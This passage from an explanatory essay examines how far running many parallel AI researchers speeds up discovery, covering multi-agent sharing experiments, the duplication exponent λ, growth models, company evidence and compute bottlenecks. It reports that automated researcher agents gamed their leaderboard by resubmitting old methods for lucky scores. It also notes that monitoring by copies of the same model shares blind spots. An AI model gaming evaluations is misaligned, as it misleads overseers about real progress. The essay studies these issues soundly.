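| Ten actors feeding one learner | 5% |
| Everyone connected | 0% |
| Ten workers pooling gradients | 0% |

Ten agents that shared nothing did about as well as the small-world group, so full sharing was worse than no sharing on this task. The visiting pairs were also clearly the best at finding the one good path among ten.

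With a single path, ten workers pooling gradients solved the task after about 36,000 training steps, compared with 648,000 for a single agent, though the same arrangement had failed completely with merging paths. The ten workers also used a different learning method, so the 18-fold difference isn't a pure speed-up. Among the groups that exchanged records, who was connected to whom made no significant difference. Full sharing seems to work best when there is one good approach and the agents only need to get better at it, which is closer to packing a phone than to doing research.

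Nisioti and colleagues explain the failures by measuring how varied the stored records were. On the single path, full connection gave each agent the most varied store but made the ten stores much alike, so the group had less variety overall. Enlarging the group improved results in partly connected networks and worsened them in fully connected ones. Variety doesn't fully explain the results, because with ten paths the small-world network collected the most varied records but still did worse than the visiting pairs. The experiments used small symbolic puzzles and a simple navigation task, which are very different from research.

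They also don't show that AI researchers should hide results from one another. The seeded agents in the corridor simulation shared all their data and still spread out, because each interpreted it differently. A group suffers when everyone draws the same conclusion about what to try next.

### Why 100 researchers don't make 100 times as many discoveries

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. If two teams do the same work, the second team's result is mostly worthless, because everyone can already use an idea once one team has had it.

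Economists allow for this *duplication effect* by assuming that the output of N researchers grows as

N^λ

where λ (lambda) is 1 if nobody repeats anyone else's work and lower if they do. With λ at 0.5, 100 copies produce √100 = 10 times as many discoveries as one copy. With λ at 0.75 they produce 32 times as many, and with λ at 0.25 only about three times as many.

Suppose 100 copies of one model each choose a research idea to test, and all of them consider the same ten ideas the most promising. Together they will test those ten ideas about ten times each and learn ten times as much as one copy would, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. If each copy instead chose at random from 100 equally good ideas, they would test about 63 different ones. A thousand copies that all preferred the same ten ideas would still test only ten, so λ can change as the group grows.

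The speed-ups in earlier cases have the same form. The best possible speed-up for k slot machine players who exchange results once is about √k, or a λ of 0.5, and with nine exchanges the exponent rises to 0.9. OpenAI Five learned 2.5 times as fast with eight times the machines, which gives an exponent of log 2.5/log 8, or 0.44. These exponents measure how fast agents learn one task, not how fast researchers make discoveries, but the slot machine result suggests that λ depends on how researchers communicate as well as on the subject.

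According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic considers it possible that companies of 100 people will do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If "work" means hours of research and λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in work would produce 10 times as many discoveries, and a thousandfold increase would produce about 32 times as many.

### What past progress reveals about λ

The obvious way to estimate λ is to compare how fast research effort grew in the past with how fast the technology improved. But another effect gets in the way, because discoveries usually get harder to make as the easy ones run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model of research by the economist Charles Jones that includes both effects. Leaving out a constant, it can be written as

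growth rate of A = N^λ / A^β

Here A is *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can reach the same performance with half the computation, and β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort (N) and algorithmic efficiency (A) each roughly triple every year. For growth to stay steady at those rates, N^λ and A^β must rise equally fast, so λ and β must be equal. Both could be 1, 0.5 or 0.25, because historical growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β, which they put at about 1.

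The ratio is enough for some purposes, but it doesn't show what a sudden increase in researchers would do. Say that research effort rises a hundredfold overnight and then stays constant. The model gives these times for algorithmic efficiency to triple, which used to take a year:

| λ and β | Immediate increase in the rate of progress | Time to triple efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 times | 7 days |
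| 0.5 | 10 times | 7 weeks |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 19 weeks |

All three rows fit the same history, so steady past growth can't determine λ. Yet λ matters most when the number of AI researchers rises suddenly.

Even the ratio λ/β is uncertain. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues collected put yearly algorithmic progress between 1.5 times, for the first stage of training at small scale, and 10 times, for all of training. If research effort tripled each year, the ratio would be 0.4 with the lowest figure and 2.1 with the highest. The figures for effort are also rough, because they come partly from the total number of employees at AI companies, many of whom aren't researchers, and because no company has published how much it spends on running AI researchers.

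### Five AI researchers and a shared forum

Watching AI researchers at work is a better way to learn about parallel research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system, developed largely at Anthropic, in which five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find ways of training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included deception and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

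The work started with a survey of earlier research, written by four other agents. Each researcher then repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours:

1. It read the survey, its own notes and the results so far, and searched the web.
2. It ranked a few possible training methods and described the best one in a short paper.
3. A monitoring program checked that the method broke no rules, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
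4. The researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program tested the trained model, and the result went on a leaderboard and a forum, together with the code.

Each researcher could therefore extend the others' methods. A method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement it achieved on three to five tests. With only two tests, for example, shares of 40 per cent and 10 per cent would give a score of √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 per cent. A method that achieved no improvement on one of its tests scored zero overall.

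For each of the ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test the researchers had never seen. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, it beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours for which people proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the 28 people each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and revise it.

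The best score in a large search also tends to overstate how good the winning method is. The team's result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and each score includes some luck. If all 150 were equally good and their errors followed a normal distribution, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Some agents exploited this luck. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an old method in the hope of a better score. With more researchers, lucky scores become more common, and some computing has to go to repeating the tests.

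Chen and colleagues removed the forum from one run on sycophancy, so that the five researchers worked without reading one another's results. The score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. In a similar comparison, removing the initial survey lowered the score from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. They ran each condition only once, and the complete system's score differed between the two comparisons by 6.1 points, about as much as the 6.2-point drop from removing the forum. So the experiment suggests that sharing helps but can't show by how much.

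The researchers' methods also became similar. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on better answers that it had written itself. On power-seeking, 95 per cent used *preference optimization*, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant approach in the published literature, which all five agents had read. On two of the behaviours, however, the agents switched to a different kind of training when it gave better results. Across the ten behaviours, teams that explored a wider range of ideas did no better than teams that explored a narrower one.

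This may mean that the tasks were like the single path in SAPIENS, with one good approach that only needed refining. It could also mean that none of the teams explored widely enough to find anything much better.

None of these runs gives a value for λ, because the main experiments always used five agents. Testing other team sizes would be fairly cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so running teams of 1, 5, 25 and 125 agents for 48 hours would cost about $30,000 plus the GPUs. If 25 agents reached a given score in a fifth of the time one agent took, λ would be log 5/log 25, or 0.5, for that kind of research.

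### Evidence from whole companies

Tests of individual models are weak evidence of how fast a company's research is moving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point about public benchmarks and uses the company's own records instead. Several figures from such records are now public, and they look very different.

Some of the available figures measure activity. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

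Other estimates come from surveys of how much faster people think they work. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

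The figure that comes closest to measuring collective progress is much lower. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

The first and last of these can't be combined to estimate λ unless we know how much the agents increased Anthropic's research effort. Anthropic already had a large staff before it had any agents, so going from one agent to 30,000 didn't multiply its effort by 30,000. If it had, and the rate of progress had less than doubled, λ would have to be below log 2/log 30,000, or 0.07, which would make parallel research almost useless. If the agents only tripled the effort, the same calculation would allow any λ up to 0.63. Nobody outside the company can tell which multiple is closer to the truth, since many of the agents may do routine programming and an agent isn't equivalent to a researcher.

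The models also improved during this time, and the company bought more chips. Some discoveries take months to appear in a finished model. To isolate λ, a company would have to vary the number of agents while keeping the model and the computing power for experiments the same. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research. Most of this evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

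### Does progress feed itself?

Better models speed up research, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. They can partly answer this without knowing λ.

They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in training computing adds about 15 points, and they assume that a tenfold increase in algorithmic efficiency does the same, so one point corresponds to roughly a 15 per cent gain in efficiency. If the ratio λ/β is 1, a 15 per cent gain in efficiency eventually requires 15 per cent more research effort. So if each new point raises research effort by more than 15 per cent, it leads to more than one further point and progress accelerates by itself.

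Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when the gain from using AI was not clearly above zero. If research has become four times as productive since then, each point has added about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That is below the threshold, so the loop would make progress faster without running away. One extra point would lead to a little over half a point, then about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 1.3 further points.

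This conclusion is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent, and the loop's estimated 9 per cent would already exceed it. But the 9 per cent is based on a survey answer that is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and expect the effect of each point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

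Such an acceleration could also be narrow. AI researchers might keep improving at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at work that is hard to score. The measured efficiency of training would then improve far faster than the models' usefulness in most jobs.

### What all the copies have to wait for

AI research requires experiments, and all the copies at a company run theirs on the same supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the rest. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same chips, each would get a hundredth as many experiments. The researchers themselves would also run on chips, which would leave fewer for experiments.

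How much this matters depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study in which researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour and computing can partly replace each other and labour always accounts for a third of the cost, 100 times the labour raises research effort by 100^(1/3), or 4.6 times. With λ at 0.5, progress then becomes 2.2 times as fast. If experiments can't be replaced at all, the gain stops when the chips are fully used. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one attempt to measure how far thought can replace experiments, and it was inconclusive.

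Small experiments can help if their results hold for large models. Chen and colleagues found that the best methods from their search still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size. But leading models are hundreds of times larger than the ones their agents experimented on, and there is evidence that many past discoveries helped mainly at large scale. AI researchers that could run only small experiments might miss such discoveries.

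Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many chips are available. Chen's researchers could try so many methods because training took half an hour. They warn that more serious faults may appear only when a model has worked on something for days. Thirty two-day experiments run one after another take two months, and adding researchers doesn't shorten any of them. Experiments outside the computer take even longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites Anthropic's example that no amount of intelligence can reveal early what a drug does over decades of use.

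People can also be the bottleneck. The Decoder reports that human code review has become one at Anthropic. If review took a tenth of a project's time and agents did everything else instantly, the project would be only ten times as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to the parts of a problem that AI can't yet improve. Suppose agents can make only half of the computing in a training run more efficient. Even if they eliminate that half entirely, the run still needs half as much computing as before, so efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains of this sort to come in spurts, with fast progress until the part that agents can't improve accounts for most of the computing.

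Copies also share blind spots, which more computing doesn't remove. If five reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 5 if they are copies that miss it for the same reason. In Chen's system, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved each method and confirmed cases of cheating. The 2.4 per cent that it caught can't include any kind of cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

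### Giving each copy a different approach

A company might reduce duplication and blind spots among its AI copies by telling them to work differently. It can give each copy its own starting idea, which no one can do with 100 human researchers who have their own careers and opinions.

Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different idea from human researchers, and the team did no better than a team that chose its own ideas. In a larger test, 30 runs that each began with a human idea performed about as well as 30 runs without one.

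These results are only weak evidence against the reply, because the assigned ideas added little variety. The agents had to try the idea they were given, but could then drop it for something else. The ideas weren't unusual either. An AI judge rated the novelty of the best human ideas at 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power-seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' own winning methods.

Chen and colleagues saw a larger effect when they let agents proceed only with methods that the judge found sufficiently new. The novelty of the winning methods rose to 64 and 66, and they scored at least as well as the usual methods on the tests that the agents were trying to improve on. In a separate test with short simulated conversations, the new method was much better at preventing power-seeking but worse at preventing sycophancy. There was only one run for each behaviour, so this is only weak evidence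 that forcing variety can help agents find methods they would otherwise overlook.

The SAPIENS results suggest that forcing variety for part of the time may help. A company could divide its AI researchers into small teams that work separately for a few days and then exchange results, as the visiting pairs did. It could also use models from different developers, which may share fewer blind spots, or give each team a different part of the literature to read.

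This would reduce duplication, but 100 copies also need 100 approaches worth trying. Suppose the most promising approach has a 50 per cent chance of working, the next 25 per cent, the next 12.5 per cent, and so on. One copy working on the best approach would average half a success. A hundred copies, each working on a different approach, would average about one success in total, only twice as many, even with no duplicated work.
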